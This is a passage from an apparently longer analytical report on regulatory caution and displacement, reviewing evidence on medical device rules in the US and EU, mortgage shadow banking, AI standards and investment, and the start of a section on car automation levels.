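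Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as CT scanners. Companies usually bring these to market through the 510(k) route, by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study are often enough. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could badly injure them, such as pacemakers. For these, a company is supposed to obtain premarket approval, which generally requires clinical trials showing that the device is safe and effective.

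Europe's system dated from a 1993 directive. A company took its device to a notified body, a private organisation that a member state had authorised to check products. Europe had more than 70, and a company could choose any that covered its type of device. Once the notified body was satisfied, the company could attach the CE mark and sell in every member state. Even for a high-risk device, the company only had to show that the product was safe and performed as intended, which usually took smaller and cheaper trials than the FDA required.

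Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, reviewed 20 studies of the US and European systems. One, by Boston Consulting Group and the California Healthcare Institute, found that devices needing premarket approval reached Europe about three years before the United States. For 510(k) devices the gap was about four months, and by 2010 it had shrunk to 18 days. Kramer and colleagues call the study's methods obscure and think they may favour the industry's view. But a consultant who traced 23 high-risk devices approved in both places found that all of them reached Europe first, by 3.5 years on average.

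American caution delayed only a small part of the market, because full premarket approvals made up about 1 percent of newly marketed devices. The evidence behind those approvals was often thinner than the FDA's reputation suggests. Of 123 studies that supported approvals of heart and vascular devices between 2000 and 2007, only 27 percent randomised their patients. The FDA also cleared 228 submissions for high-risk (Class III) devices through the easier 510(k) route between 2003 and 2007.

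### The record of devices that came to Europe first

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. The FDA also approved 206 of them, 129 of which Europe had approved first. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices that Europe approved first (27 percent) had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 that the United States approved first (14 percent).

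Hwang and colleagues then adjusted for time, type of treatment, regulatory route and company size, and found a hazard ratio of 2.9. This means that at any given moment a Europe-first device was nearly three times as likely to have an alert or recall. The estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2) because only 11 devices in the American group were affected.

The 232 Europe-first devices include 103 that the FDA had not approved, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*. Some of these may have been weak products that would have failed an American review, which would inflate the 27 percent. But the regression has a separate variable for devices approved only in Europe, so they should not account for the 2.9.

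The mix of devices also differs. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports a median gap between European and American approval of one month for devices that took the 510(k) route and 36.3 months for those that needed a new premarket approval. A device with a long European head start was therefore probably a risky kind of device wherever doctors used it. The adjustment for regulatory route should remove some of this difference, but none of the listed variables measures how finished a design was at launch.

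Hwang and colleagues suspect that a device's stage of development is what matters. Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016) quotes their conclusion that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm. If so, the lenient system worked partly by selection, as companies took their less finished devices to the place that would accept them.

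Differences in how problems were detected could also distort the comparison. TechNewsLit reports that the researchers searched records in the United States, Britain and Germany. They could have missed a problem that only Italian or French authorities recorded, which would make Europe-only devices look safer than they were. Popular devices probably attract more alerts because more patients have them. An alert can also concern something as minor as a software upgrade, and a watchful regulator may issue more of them. These errors would bias the comparison in different directions, and they would have to be large to explain the whole gap.

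Recalls also show only that something went wrong, and an ineffective device may never be recalled. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, looked at 27 heart and vascular devices with a CE mark. Only seven also had American approval, which came three to seven years after the CE mark. For four others, the FDA had refused approval or the American application or trial had stopped over doubts about safety or effectiveness.

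One of those four was Symplicity, a catheter treatment for high blood pressure that drugs fail to control. It received its CE mark in 2008 based on a safety study. In 2014, the American trial of 535 patients failed to meet its main goal for effectiveness. By then, European hospitals had been able to buy the device for six years.

None of this shows that American caution caused harm in Europe. If the FDA had accepted European levels of proof, the maker of an unfinished device would probably have launched it on both continents, exposing European patients to the same risk and American patients as well. The displacement claim is true only if some Europeans received a device because Americans were refused it. That could happen if a small company had money for one launch and would have chosen the United States under the looser standard, but neither study was designed to find such cases.

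### What doctors learned from heart stents

Whether people learned from the early European use matters as much as the alerts. In Gans's model, early use is worthwhile when it reveals harms that tests would miss. Grennan and Town could check this for coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open. They had monthly prices and quantities from 2004 to 2013 for 372 American hospitals and 416 in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain.

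| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on the market in an average month | 11 | 39 |
| Stents in use at an average hospital | 5 | 8 |
| Products with a published trial before entry | 86 percent | 20 percent |
| Median number of trial patients, where published | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median total trial time, where published | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier on average, and the more advanced drug-releasing stents arrived 17 months earlier. Four-fifths of the products sold in Europe never reached America, but they made up only 23 percent of the stents implanted in Europe. Hwang told TCTMD that European clinicians seemed to be waiting for American trial results before recommending a new device. Doctors can be much more cautious than the rules require, so patients received less unproven technology than the number of products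 on sale suggests.

To measure learning, Grennan and Town compared two groups of stents on sale in Europe, only one of which was also in trials for the FDA. If doctors were learning which stents were good, they should have settled on some and dropped others, and use should have become less erratic. For the stents in American trials, month-to-month volatility in use fell from 0.89 to 0.39 over two years, and average use rose. For the other stents, volatility fell only from 0.99 to 0.84.

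The difference between those two declines is not statistically significant by itself. Stronger evidence comes from the full model, which also uses changes in average use and the share of hospitals that did not use a stent. In that model, the estimate of learning from trials is clearly above zero and the estimate of learning from ordinary use is zero, though within the margin of error ordinary use could produce perhaps a quarter as much learning as a trial.

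Doctors did respond when a trial produced bad news. CoStar, a new type of stent that Johnson & Johnson had acquired, looked promising in small early samples. A large American trial then showed that it was less effective than existing stents, and CoStar's European market share collapsed.

Doctors learned little from a decade of stent use in hundreds of European hospitals because nobody systematically linked the stent a patient received to what happened to that patient afterwards. Most of what they did learn came from trials that the stricter US regulator had required. This weakens the argument that early adoption builds knowledge.

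Europe therefore gained from American caution. Grennan and Town estimate that if the United States had required no more testing than Europe did, the total value of the European stent market to patients and manufacturers would have been 6.4 percent lower. This runs contrary to the displacement claim, because the United States, while it waited, produced information that Europe used for free.

Testing also supported demand. In the model, 24 percent of patients who had a diagnostic heart scan received a stent under the European requirements. With no test results, only 12.5 percent would have, because doctors would not have trusted the products. An extra 18 months of trials would have raised the share to 29 percent. These figures hold prices and the range of products fixed, but they give some support to the view that caution can increase adoption by giving people a reason to trust a technology.

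Without American trials to learn from, Europe would have done best with trials 16 to 17 months longer than it required. If it kept learning from American trials, the best extension would have been 6 to 13 months, and the gain from it is small enough to be indistinguishable from zero in one version of the model. The FDA's policy was close to the best one. The comparison covers only the extra testing for effectiveness, since both systems asked for similar engineering and manufacturing evidence on safety.

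These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. If new stents had varied half as much in quality, extra testing would have been worth almost nothing. If a trial cost five times the assumed $1.6 million a month, longer trials could also stop being worthwhile, depending on how many products the expense kept off the market. And if no stents had existed at the start, the best extra trial would have lasted only seven or eight months, because patients who lack a good alternative lose more by waiting. Grennan and Town warn against applying the numbers to other products.

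They also asked what would happen if Europe or America tracked patients properly after sale. If tracking gave as much information as a trial at no extra cost, longer trials would be unnecessary and the gain would be 15 to 18 percent, compared with 4 to 6 percent from the best trial length alone. That is an upper limit, since patients in ordinary care are not randomised and tracking them costs money. Still, how much a country learns from early use seems to matter more than exactly when it lets the product in.

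### Why Europe tightened its rules

European politicians had been under pressure since at least 2011, when a breast implant scandal broke. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had for years filled its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade its notified body had approved, harming thousands of women. Closer inspection might have caught the fraud, but a longer trial would not have. Metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes had also caused injuries. In its *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the device rules, the European Commission blames insufficient clinical data, weak supervision of notified bodies and poor reporting by manufacturers after sale.

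The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) in 2017 and began applying it in May 2021. It began applying a sister regulation for laboratory and home tests a year later. The MDR requires more clinical evidence and more monitoring after sale. A company that wants to rely on results from a competitor's implant also now needs a contract giving it continuing access to the competitor's technical files (Svempe 2024, *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software*), and few competitors are likely to sign one.

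Svempe's review of 34 papers lists unpublished harmonised standards among the sources of uncertainty under the MDR, along with a shortage of notified bodies, higher costs and the move of most medical software into higher risk classes. Companies' reactions to the regulation therefore cannot be attributed to missing standards alone.

Devices with an old certificate can stay on the market for a transition period, which the EU has extended several times, but only if the manufacturer makes no significant changes to them. In a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, about half the device makers said they had cut back on improving their older products. This is some evidence that companies respond to such an incentive, and the AI Act's exemption for unchanged designs creates a similar one.

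It is unknown whether the MDR has made devices safer. Svempe wrote in 2024 that no data yet showed better device safety or fewer recalls. There are therefore no figures comparable to Hwang's for the stricter European system, and any comparison of Europe before and after the MDR has to rely on what companies say they lost.

### What companies say about where they launch

Industry opinion about which approval process is more predictable has shifted a lot. Kramer and colleagues cite a 2010 survey of industry leaders in which 85 percent called the European process predictable and 22 percent called the FDA's predictable. In a later survey of 104 executives, reported by MedTech Dive, 22 percent found the European process predictable and 62 percent found the American one predictable. The two surveys had different respondents, and Kramer and colleagues considered the earlier one poorly done.

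*For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU*, by Johnson, McCaney and colleagues, reports that 89 percent of companies in the later survey planned to put American approval first. It mentions Brexit and pressure on prices as other reasons for Europe's decline. UCLA Biodesign, a university programme, questioned the executives. BCG, the consultancy that had also worked on the earlier study of American delays, helped design the study and prepare the report. Johnson, McCaney and colleagues name no outside sponsor, but one of them is a managing partner at a medical technology investment firm.

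Trade associations paid for and ran the surveys with the most detail on launches. MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024) covers 138 device makers, who named their preferred market for a first approval before and after the MDR applied.

| Preferred first market | Before the MDR | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies: EU | 72 percent | 39 percent |
| Large companies: US | 14 percent | 44 percent |
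| Small and medium companies: EU | 77 percent | 58 percent |
| Small and medium companies: US | 13 percent | 23 percent |

The share of large companies that prefer Europe fell by 33 percentage points, which MedTech Europe describes as a decrease of 33 percent. Nearly half of the large companies that used to prefer Europe no longer do. The respondents recalled their earlier preference after several years of frustration with the new rules, so the survey may overstate how many used to prefer Europe. Nearly all of them had already moved some products to the new system, and the survey probably missed companies that had given up on Europe.

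Four German industry bodies, BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, surveyed 245 manufacturers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in the summer of 2025 for *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025). They say they wanted evidence to support a revision of these regulations. Forty percent of manufacturers said they no longer launch innovations in the EU because of the new rules. More than half of that group launch them elsewhere, most often in the United States.

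Of the companies that hold innovations back from Europe, somewhat more than half take them to another market, and the rest apparently don't launch them at all. This is the closest figure in the device data to a displacement share, but it is a share of companies, and the calculation in the previous section requires a share of patients. A company that holds back one minor product counts the same as one that holds back its whole pipeline.

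The European Commission paid the consultancy EY for a study that received 470 survey replies in 2023 and 2024. RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026) reports that 57 percent of respondents had reduced the range of devices they sell and 24 percent had stopped producing some or all devices for the EU market. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, also reports that 17 percent of companies stopped entirely, without reconciling this with the 24 percent figure. The Commission has less reason than a trade body to exaggerate the damage, but the respondents were still largely the ones who bear the cost.

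Doctors have less to gain commercially, but they report a similar problem. The BioMed Alliance, which represents European medical societies, accepts in its *Review of the EU medical device regulations* (2025) that the old rules needed reform, but lists the disappearance of devices among healthcare professionals' concerns. The risk is greatest for devices that treat rare conditions. In the German-speaking survey, 14 of the 22 companies with such devices had discontinued at least one. Patients who need these devices may go without, so caution can harm them even when use doesn't shift elsewhere.

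Launch counts would be a better test, but there are few. MedTech Dive reports an FDA assessment that almost two-thirds of manufacturers of novel devices plan to bring them to the United States first or at the same time as other major markets, but this figure again reflects intentions. European figures track certification rather than launches. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Experts*, reports that notified bodies had received 13,177 applications under the MDR by June 2023, but most of these probably concerned products already on sale. Checking the companies' claims would require repeating Hwang's exercise with devices first approved after 2021 and recording which regulator allowed each one onto the market first.

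### Laxer or merely more predictable?

Before 2021, Europe was both more lenient and more predictable than the United States, at least for high-risk devices, so the early data can't show whether leniency or predictability attracted companies. The reversal helps distinguish the two a little, because the FDA did not become lenient about high-risk devices to win companies back. It still generally asks for trials of effectiveness, so a company that now takes a new heart valve to America first is probably not doing so because approval is easier.

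Companies can plan for demanding rules if they know what the rules are, but the complaints in MedTech Europe's survey are mostly about uncertainty. Half the device makers had seen at least one certificate seriously delayed or refused because a notified body challenged their clinical evidence, and the most common obstacle was unclear expectations about evidence. Certifying a device's technical documentation took almost 22 months on average, and more than half of assessment time went on steps before and after the review. Asked what would help most, 28 of 96 respondents chose clear and consistent requirements and 27 chose predictable timelines.

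For moderate-risk devices, however, the United States is now both quicker and less demanding, since a 510(k) clearance often takes months and needs little clinical data. Svempe reports that 99 percent of the devices approved in America between 2015 and 2020 took that route. If the companies in the surveys mostly make such devices, many of them have moved to the laxer system. The surveys don't separate launch plans by risk class, so both explanations could be true, each for different products.

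Grennan and Town note that stent prices were lower in Europe, so the United States would have been the more attractive market if regulation had been equal. On this reading, easier approval drew companies to Europe for years despite the lower prices, and they returned to the United States when that advantage disappeared. Johnson and colleagues found that getting paid remained the leading barrier to innovation, cited by 55 of 73 chief executives and regulatory leaders.

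In MedTech Europe's survey, 80 percent of small makers of laboratory and home tests still chose Europe first, down from 92 percent. The association suspects that many lack the means to sell overseas. Some may look for a way around the rules at home instead. Svempe points out that a small software company can present its product as a wellness aid. He also notes that the EU's highest court has held that a product with no intended medical purpose doesn't need a CE mark. The same patients might then use the software without any outside check on whether it works.

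In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the MDR after concluding that weaknesses in the rules harm patients by reducing the supply of devices and hindering innovation. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026), expected the reforms to pass by that summer. Easier paperwork and faster reviews would address most of companies' complaints without lowering the standard of proof. The stent results suggest that if Europe did lower that standard, it should first build a system for tracking what happens to patients after a device goes on sale.

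## Studies of rule changes: who enters when a gate opens or tightens

Most of the evidence that device makers turned away from Europe after 2021 comes from the companies themselves. Economists prefer to study what firms do when a rule changes for some products but not others. They use a method called difference-in-differences, in which they measure the change in the affected group and subtract the change over the same years in a similar group that kept its old rules. The remainder is the estimated effect. Suppose patents for one kind of device rise from 8 to 20 a year after the FDA relaxes its requirements, while patents for comparable devices rise from 8 to 10. The estimated effect is 10 extra patents a year.

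Comparing two groups of devices within one country avoids the differences in prices, courts and how hospitals pay that prevent a comparison of America with Europe from isolating a rule's effect. The method still assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if the rule had not changed. Nobody can observe that trend, so researchers check whether the groups moved together in the years before the change.

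Displacement can make the method overstate a rule's effect. If a strict rule drives ten companies out of one product and into the product used for comparison, one group loses ten and the other gains ten. The estimate is then a loss of twenty, although no company has stopped work. Careful researchers therefore check whether the comparison group gained the companies that the other group lost, which also provides evidence about displacement.

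### Going first without agreed criteria

A company that brings the FDA the first device of its kind has no earlier application to copy. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, measured the effect on review time using 847 high-risk devices submitted for approval between 1977 and 2007. The devices fall into 249 product codes, which are narrow FDA categories such as drug-releasing stents or silicone breast implants. The first company in a category spent 34 percent longer in review than the second, a difference of 7.2 months. The journal version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), estimates that such a delay costs more than 7 percent of the total expense of bringing the device to market.

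Among drugs for the same group of diseases, each later place in the queue was associated with a review about 2 percent longer, compared with about 1 percent shorter among devices. Drug applications have well-defined contents, but devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and the FDA accepts many kinds of trial for them. Device companies often learn what evidence the FDA wants only after they have applied.

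Stern tested whether reviews are slow because reviewers need time to understand a new technology. She could do this because the FDA sometimes opens a new category for a technology it already knows. It approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in the 1980s. From the late 1990s it put some defibrillators in new categories because their design had changed, for example by using two electrodes. The first device in each new category still had a long review. Once Stern had accounted for whether the category was new, whether the technology was new made no further difference to review time.

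For nine device types, the FDA had already approved several products when it published formal guidance on how it would evaluate applications. The guidance shortened reviews of later applications by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the reductions for four of the types: 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents, 5.5 for stents used in blood vessels, 4.9 for catheter ablation devices and 2.8 for heart valves.

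This supports the critics of waiting on one point, since missing criteria can delay a product even when the regulator understands the technology. Kilian and colleagues heard of the same problem from the European manufacturer that did not know which validation methods an assessor would accept. Svempe, who applies Stern's distinction to European makers of medical software, adds that start-ups often lack the knowledge to deal with the rules and have to pay for expertise.

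The FDA received the first application for a drug-releasing stent in 2002 and issued its guidance in 2008, after five applications and four approvals. If every company had waited for the guidance, the agency would have had far less experience to base it on. Reviewers also had more practice by then, so the guidance may not explain all the time saved. The data also cover only approved devices, so they leave out any company that gave up because it couldn't tell what the agency wanted.

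The delay also affected which firms entered first. Among makers of heart devices, financially constrained firms made up a 25 to 52 percent smaller share of first entrants than of later ones, depending on how Stern defined "constrained." FDAnews reported that in an early version of the study, small firms made up 7 to 17 percent of first entrants in devices, compared with 36 to 55 percent in pharmaceuticals.

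That is nearly the opposite of what the displacement claim predicts. The lack of criteria left the newest devices to wealthy companies, which also have the most to lose in court. Displacement requires a way to avoid the approval process, but nobody could lawfully sell one of these devices in America without the FDA's approval. Some small firms may have gone to Europe instead, but American approval records can't show that.

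Six months is also short compared with the delay in European AI standards. In the earlier example of the hospital's scans, a six-month wait passes the break-even point only at the faster of the two rates, and only barely.

### When the FDA relaxed its rules

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied device types that the FDA moved to a lower risk class. Twelve of them, including daily-wear soft contact lenses and artificial blood vessels, went from Class III to Class II on the agency's own initiative, so their makers no longer needed full premarket approval. In a 2010 survey of mostly early-stage companies, the average reported cost of dealing with the FDA was $75 million for full approval and $24 million for the Class II route.

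Companies could not easily predict these moves. The contact lens move took about ten years, partly because the evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications. Rogers leaves out the changes that companies had petitioned for, where patents jumped in the year of the announcement. Companies presumably ask for lighter rules when they have something ready to sell, so including those cases would exaggerate the effect of the rules.

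The study uses three comparison groups: device types with a similar record before the change, types that treat similar conditions, and types whose rules the FDA relaxed only later. The table shows the results against the first group, which Rogers prefers.

| Per device type, per year | Average before the move to Class II | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.25 | 11.62 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | 3.00 |
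| Firms with FDA experience entering the device type | 0.28 | 1.38 |
| Firms submitting to the FDA for the first time | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Reports of hospitalisation | 0.25 | 2.97 |
| Reports of death | 0.08 | 0.89 |

Patents rose by about 140 percent and submissions by about 315 percent. Entry by first-time firms rose by 600 percent, from about one firm per device type every fourteen years to one every two years. Still, more than three-quarters of the extra entrants were firms that had dealt with the FDA before. Among patenting firms, most of the increase came from newcomers, with about six more first-time firms a year and less than one more established firm. The lighter rules seem to have attracted many new inventors, while experienced companies brought most of the extra products to the FDA.

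The least experienced quarter of firms increased their submissions by about 850 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced quarter. To check whether large companies were setting up small subsidiaries to limit their liability, Rogers looked into 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary.

The most useful result for the displacement claim concerns devices whose rules did not change. If the strict rules on contact lenses had pushed inventors into neighbouring products, those products should have lost inventors once the rules relaxed. Rogers found no such spillover among devices that treat similar conditions. So the work missing under the strict rules mostly wasn't happening in a neighbouring category, and it seems not to have happened at all, at least in the United States.

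Work may still have moved abroad. Submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, too quickly for companies to have invented much in response. Rogers suggests that some of the submitted products were already on sale in Europe, where the rules were more lenient, but does not estimate how many.

### Whether the devices became more dangerous

Rogers concludes that severe adverse events did not increase after the moves from Class III to Class II, but the table gives reason for doubt. Reports of hospitalisation rose by about three a year from an average of one every four years, a statistically significant increase. Reports of deaths rose by almost one a year, which is significant only by a looser test. Against the other two comparison groups, the rise in hospitalisations is about as large, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. With twelve device types, the study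 could miss a consistent, significant rise even if the real increase were large.

Reports may also have increased without the devices becoming more dangerous, because companies were submitting about four times as many products and many more patients may have been using them. Dividing the reports by the number of procedures would help, but Rogers could match only three of the twelve device types to insurance claims.

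The results look better for devices that moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing and hospital beds. Hospitalisation reports fell by 61 to 71 percent compared with the number expected without the change. After about seven years, recalls also began to fall below those of similar devices, eventually by about half.

Rogers's main explanation is lawsuits. In the 1990s, many makers of Class II devices could defend against injury claims by citing their compliance with the FDA's rules. Once the FDA stopped reviewing a device, its maker lost this defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. The incentive should be weaker for a small firm, which can go bankrupt and leave most of the damages unpaid. Consistent with this, larger firms became much more likely to file patents that mention safety, while small firms responded less and their serious events fell less.

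In 2015 the FDA dropped its review of more than 200 other Class II device types, most of which already had little protection from lawsuits. Rogers found no significant change in safety in either direction. This suggests that liability, and not lighter review alone, explains the earlier improvement, and that the review had not been doing much for the safety of these products.

Certification is an unreliable sign of caution. If courts accept a certificate as a defence, a certified company pays for less of the harm it causes than an uncertified rival with assets to lose. Rogers proposes that small firms should have to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer has a reason to check on them. Regulators could require the same of a start-up selling AI before a standard exists.

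Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, doubts that the injury reports can support firm conclusions about safety. His *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a set of slides about an earlier draft of the paper, points out that the FDA's database expanded in steps. It added reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, around the time the FDA moved many devices to Class I. The earlier years are therefore a poor baseline for the later ones, because the database covered fewer sources of reports.

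In the preferred comparison, the moves to Class I reduced hospitalisation reports by an estimated 1.77 per device type per year, from a starting average of 0.14. A count can't fall below zero, so the estimate must mean that reports about comparable devices rose after 1996 and reports about the relaxed devices rose much less. That could be because the relaxed devices were safer, or because the comparison devices had more manufacturers' reports to add.

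Rogers answers that serious reports from sources other than manufacturers fell too. The recalls are probably better evidence, because a company can't easily hide one, but the recall data begin only in 2000, after the devices had changed class. Fiedler's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the FDA chose which Class III devices to regulate less strictly. Those devices had very different profiles from the rest of the class, so relaxing the rules for the rest could have different results.

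### Old devices and new AI

The effect on safety also depended on how long a type of device had existed. Rogers dates each type from its first patent, published study or FDA submission and measures the share of injury reports that were serious. After a move from Class III to Class II, this share tended to rise for younger types and fall for older ones, with the dividing line estimated at about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the line was about 63 years. Spinal fusion devices, for example, date from a 1953 surgical paper, 55 years before the FDA moved them to Class II.

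These thresholds come from lines fitted to scattered results for individual device types, so 30 years might easily be 20 or 40. When Rogers uses the number of serious events instead of their share, the effect of age is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The general idea is still sensible, because after decades of use doctors and manufacturers know how a device fails, and a regulator can write that knowledge into a standard and check less before sale.

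More than 80 percent of Class III device types are past the 30-year mark, which Rogers takes as a reason to relax the rules for more of them. Very little of the AI that hospitals are now considering would qualify. Scan readers that learn from large sets of images are about a decade old, and medical chatbots are younger. A seller could claim a longer history by counting the simpler programs that marked suspicious spots on X-rays in the 1990s. But age matters because years of use show how a device fails, and a new model can fail in ways its predecessor did not. A software update may also make some of what users have learned out of date.

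Rogers accepts that the results describe improvements to established technologies. They therefore don't conflict with Hwang's finding that devices approved first in Europe had more safety alerts, because those devices were new and most lacked decades of use in which faults could have been found.

Nanomedicine, which uses particles of 100 nanometres or less, is a younger technology. In *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process*, Kwon, Youtie and colleagues (2022) found that uncertainty over a regulatory approach to the field in 2007 slowed the move from research to technical applications, particularly in its newest topics, and attributed this to companies holding back. This agrees with Stern that unclear rules delay products, and suggests that the delay is worst where a technology is newest. However, companies holding back is not enough to support the displacement claim,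 which also requires others to go ahead.

### Mortgages that left the banks

European medical device regulation since 2021 is the obvious place to study tighter rules, but good data have been slow to arrive. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, describes two recent contributions, an economic model and another survey. In the model, a company's patent keeps running while it waits for a certificate, so a slower assessment leaves less time to sell without competition. Under the model, three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13 percent. Neither contribution compares devices affected by the new rules with unaffected ones. Such a comparison is possible for software, since the regulation moved most but not all medical software into higher risk classes.

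After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators tightened the rules for banks. Shadow banks, which compete with banks but make loans without taking deposits, face much lighter supervision. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) report in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* that shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

They examined four ways the burden on banks grew: higher capital requirements, the treatment of mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect borrowers' payments for a fee), lawsuits over mortgages, and the transfer of some banks to another federal supervisor after theirs closed. Each affected some local markets more than others because different banks operated in them. Banks cut lending more where the burden grew more, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

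This is the clearest case of displacement in these studies. A rule made supervised lenders more cautious, and some of their business moved to less supervised lenders. Not all of it moved, even though lenders in this market offer similar loans and borrowers can apply online.

Buchak and colleagues use a model of the mortgage market to attribute about 60 percent of the growth in shadow banks to regulation and about 30 percent to technology. These shares are approximate. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* summarises a May 2017 draft that gave up to 55 percent for regulation and 35 percent for technology. Sarto and Wang (2023) propose a different cause, falling interest rates. Banks fund themselves with cheap deposits, an advantage that shrinks as rates fall.

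The 60 percent figure is regulation's share of the growth in shadow banks. It differs from the displacement share, which is the fraction of the banks' lost lending that went to shadow banks. Suppose the new rules lead banks to make 100 fewer loans. If shadow banks make 50 of those loans and grow by 83 loans in all, regulation accounts for 60 percent of their growth and the displacement share is 50 percent. If they make 20 of those loans and grow by 33, regulation still accounts for 60 percent, but the displacement share is 20 percent. Anyone who uses the mortgage case to predict how much AI use will move needs the displacement share.

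Some borrowers may also have had good reasons to switch. Online lenders appeared to offer better service, for which they charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more. These lenders could grow partly because the government helped them while restraining banks. According to Chicago Booth, they relied almost entirely on the support that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, give to the mortgage market.

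Loans moved easily in this market because the substitute was legal and almost identical, its suppliers had money to lend, and borrowers could choose it without asking the bank. A railway's signalling system meets none of these conditions, and neither does a hospital's scan reader, since patients rarely choose who reads their scans. A free chatbot that an employee can open at work meets nearly all of them.

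Amit Seru, who co-wrote the mortgage study, concluded in a 2019 lecture that an analysis of any policy should consider its effects on banks and shadow banks together. The advice also suits a hospital's AI policy, because a ban on unapproved tools can look successful in the hospital's purchasing records while staff use those tools on their own phones.

### Standards and investment in AI

None of the rule changes so far involves an AI standard. Canayaz and Wang (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, study how companies' spending changes after international bodies publish AI standards. They expect technical standards to increase spending. In their model, a firm has to choose between two competing AI technologies and can't fully recover its money if it picks the wrong one. A technical standard endorses one of them, so the firm does better to wait for the standard, for reasons unrelated to safety.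 Standards on privacy and ethics should reduce spending, because they restrict what a firm can do with either technology.

Testing this is difficult because a promising technology attracts both standards and investment. Canayaz and Wang needed something that changes the number of standards but is unrelated to companies' prospects, and they chose the rotation of temporary seats on the United Nations Security Council. Earlier research had found that countries receive more aid from the permanent members while holding a temporary seat, which hints at an exchange of favours. Canayaz and Wang find that the number of AI standards from committees led by permanent members changes when the temporary members change. They use only this variation to estimate the effect of standards on firms.

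The effects here are in standard deviations, a unit for how much a quantity normally varies. When the number of standards from American-led committees rises by one standard deviation, the average American firm's research spending rises by 0.24 standard deviations, relative to firms in other countries that lead committees. Standards on machine learning raise spending on buildings and equipment by 0.22 standard deviations, while standards on privacy reduce research spending by 0.61.

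These results fit the idea that firms wait for technical standards, the first step in the displacement claim. They also suggest that the content of a standard matters as much as its arrival. The safety standard that a hospital is waiting for could encourage or discourage adoption, since it would settle which tests an assessor accepts but also rule out some products.

However, Canayaz and Wang use a very broad definition of an AI standard, counting 5,456 of them going back to 1972. Almost a third come from a single committee on the exchange of industrial data, and the categories include programming languages such as Pascal and BASIC. The international committee devoted to AI is only one of many on the list. The study is therefore better evidence about digital standards in general than about documents like EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act.

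The Security Council method also relies on a questionable assumption, that a change of seats affects companies only through standards. A country that receives more aid may also sign trade deals, which could change how much American firms invest. The result also depends on just three countries, because the United States, Britain and France are the only permanent members that lead any of the committees.

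Total spending on research and equipment is also an indirect measure of whether a hospital or railway has adopted AI, and it doesn't measure harm. Canayaz and Wang find that countries' AI investment and patents also rise after standards appear, but national totals can't show whether the careful users were the ones who had been waiting.

Canayaz and Wang's main estimates are relative, so displacement is a problem here too. American firms' lead over other firms would grow whether a standard from an American-led committee caused them to invest more or shifted investment to them from Japanese firms. Canayaz and Wang suspect that countries leading a committee promote standards that suit their own companies. If they are right, a country whose companies wait for a standard without helping to write it may find that it favours another country's products.

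## Cars: certified automation, driver-supervised automation and robotaxis

Rogers found no sign that strict FDA rules had pushed companies into neighbouring products. Cars are a more promising place to look, because the law treats a car that lets its owner watch a film in traffic very differently from one whose owner must watch the road, even though a carmaker can use much the same cameras, computers and software in both.

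### Who counts as the driver

SAE International, an engineering society, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3 the car drives itself under specified conditions, and the person in the driver's seat only has to respond when the car asks. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human supervision within its limits, which is what makes a robotaxi possible. Level 5 would have no such limits, and no such vehicle exists yet, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (The IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund.)

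The difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is who has to watch the road, which usually also determines who is responsible for a crash. A higher level doesn't mean that a system can do more. A Level 2 system may cope with a busy city centre while a Level 3 system works only on certain motorways.

### What the software standards ask for

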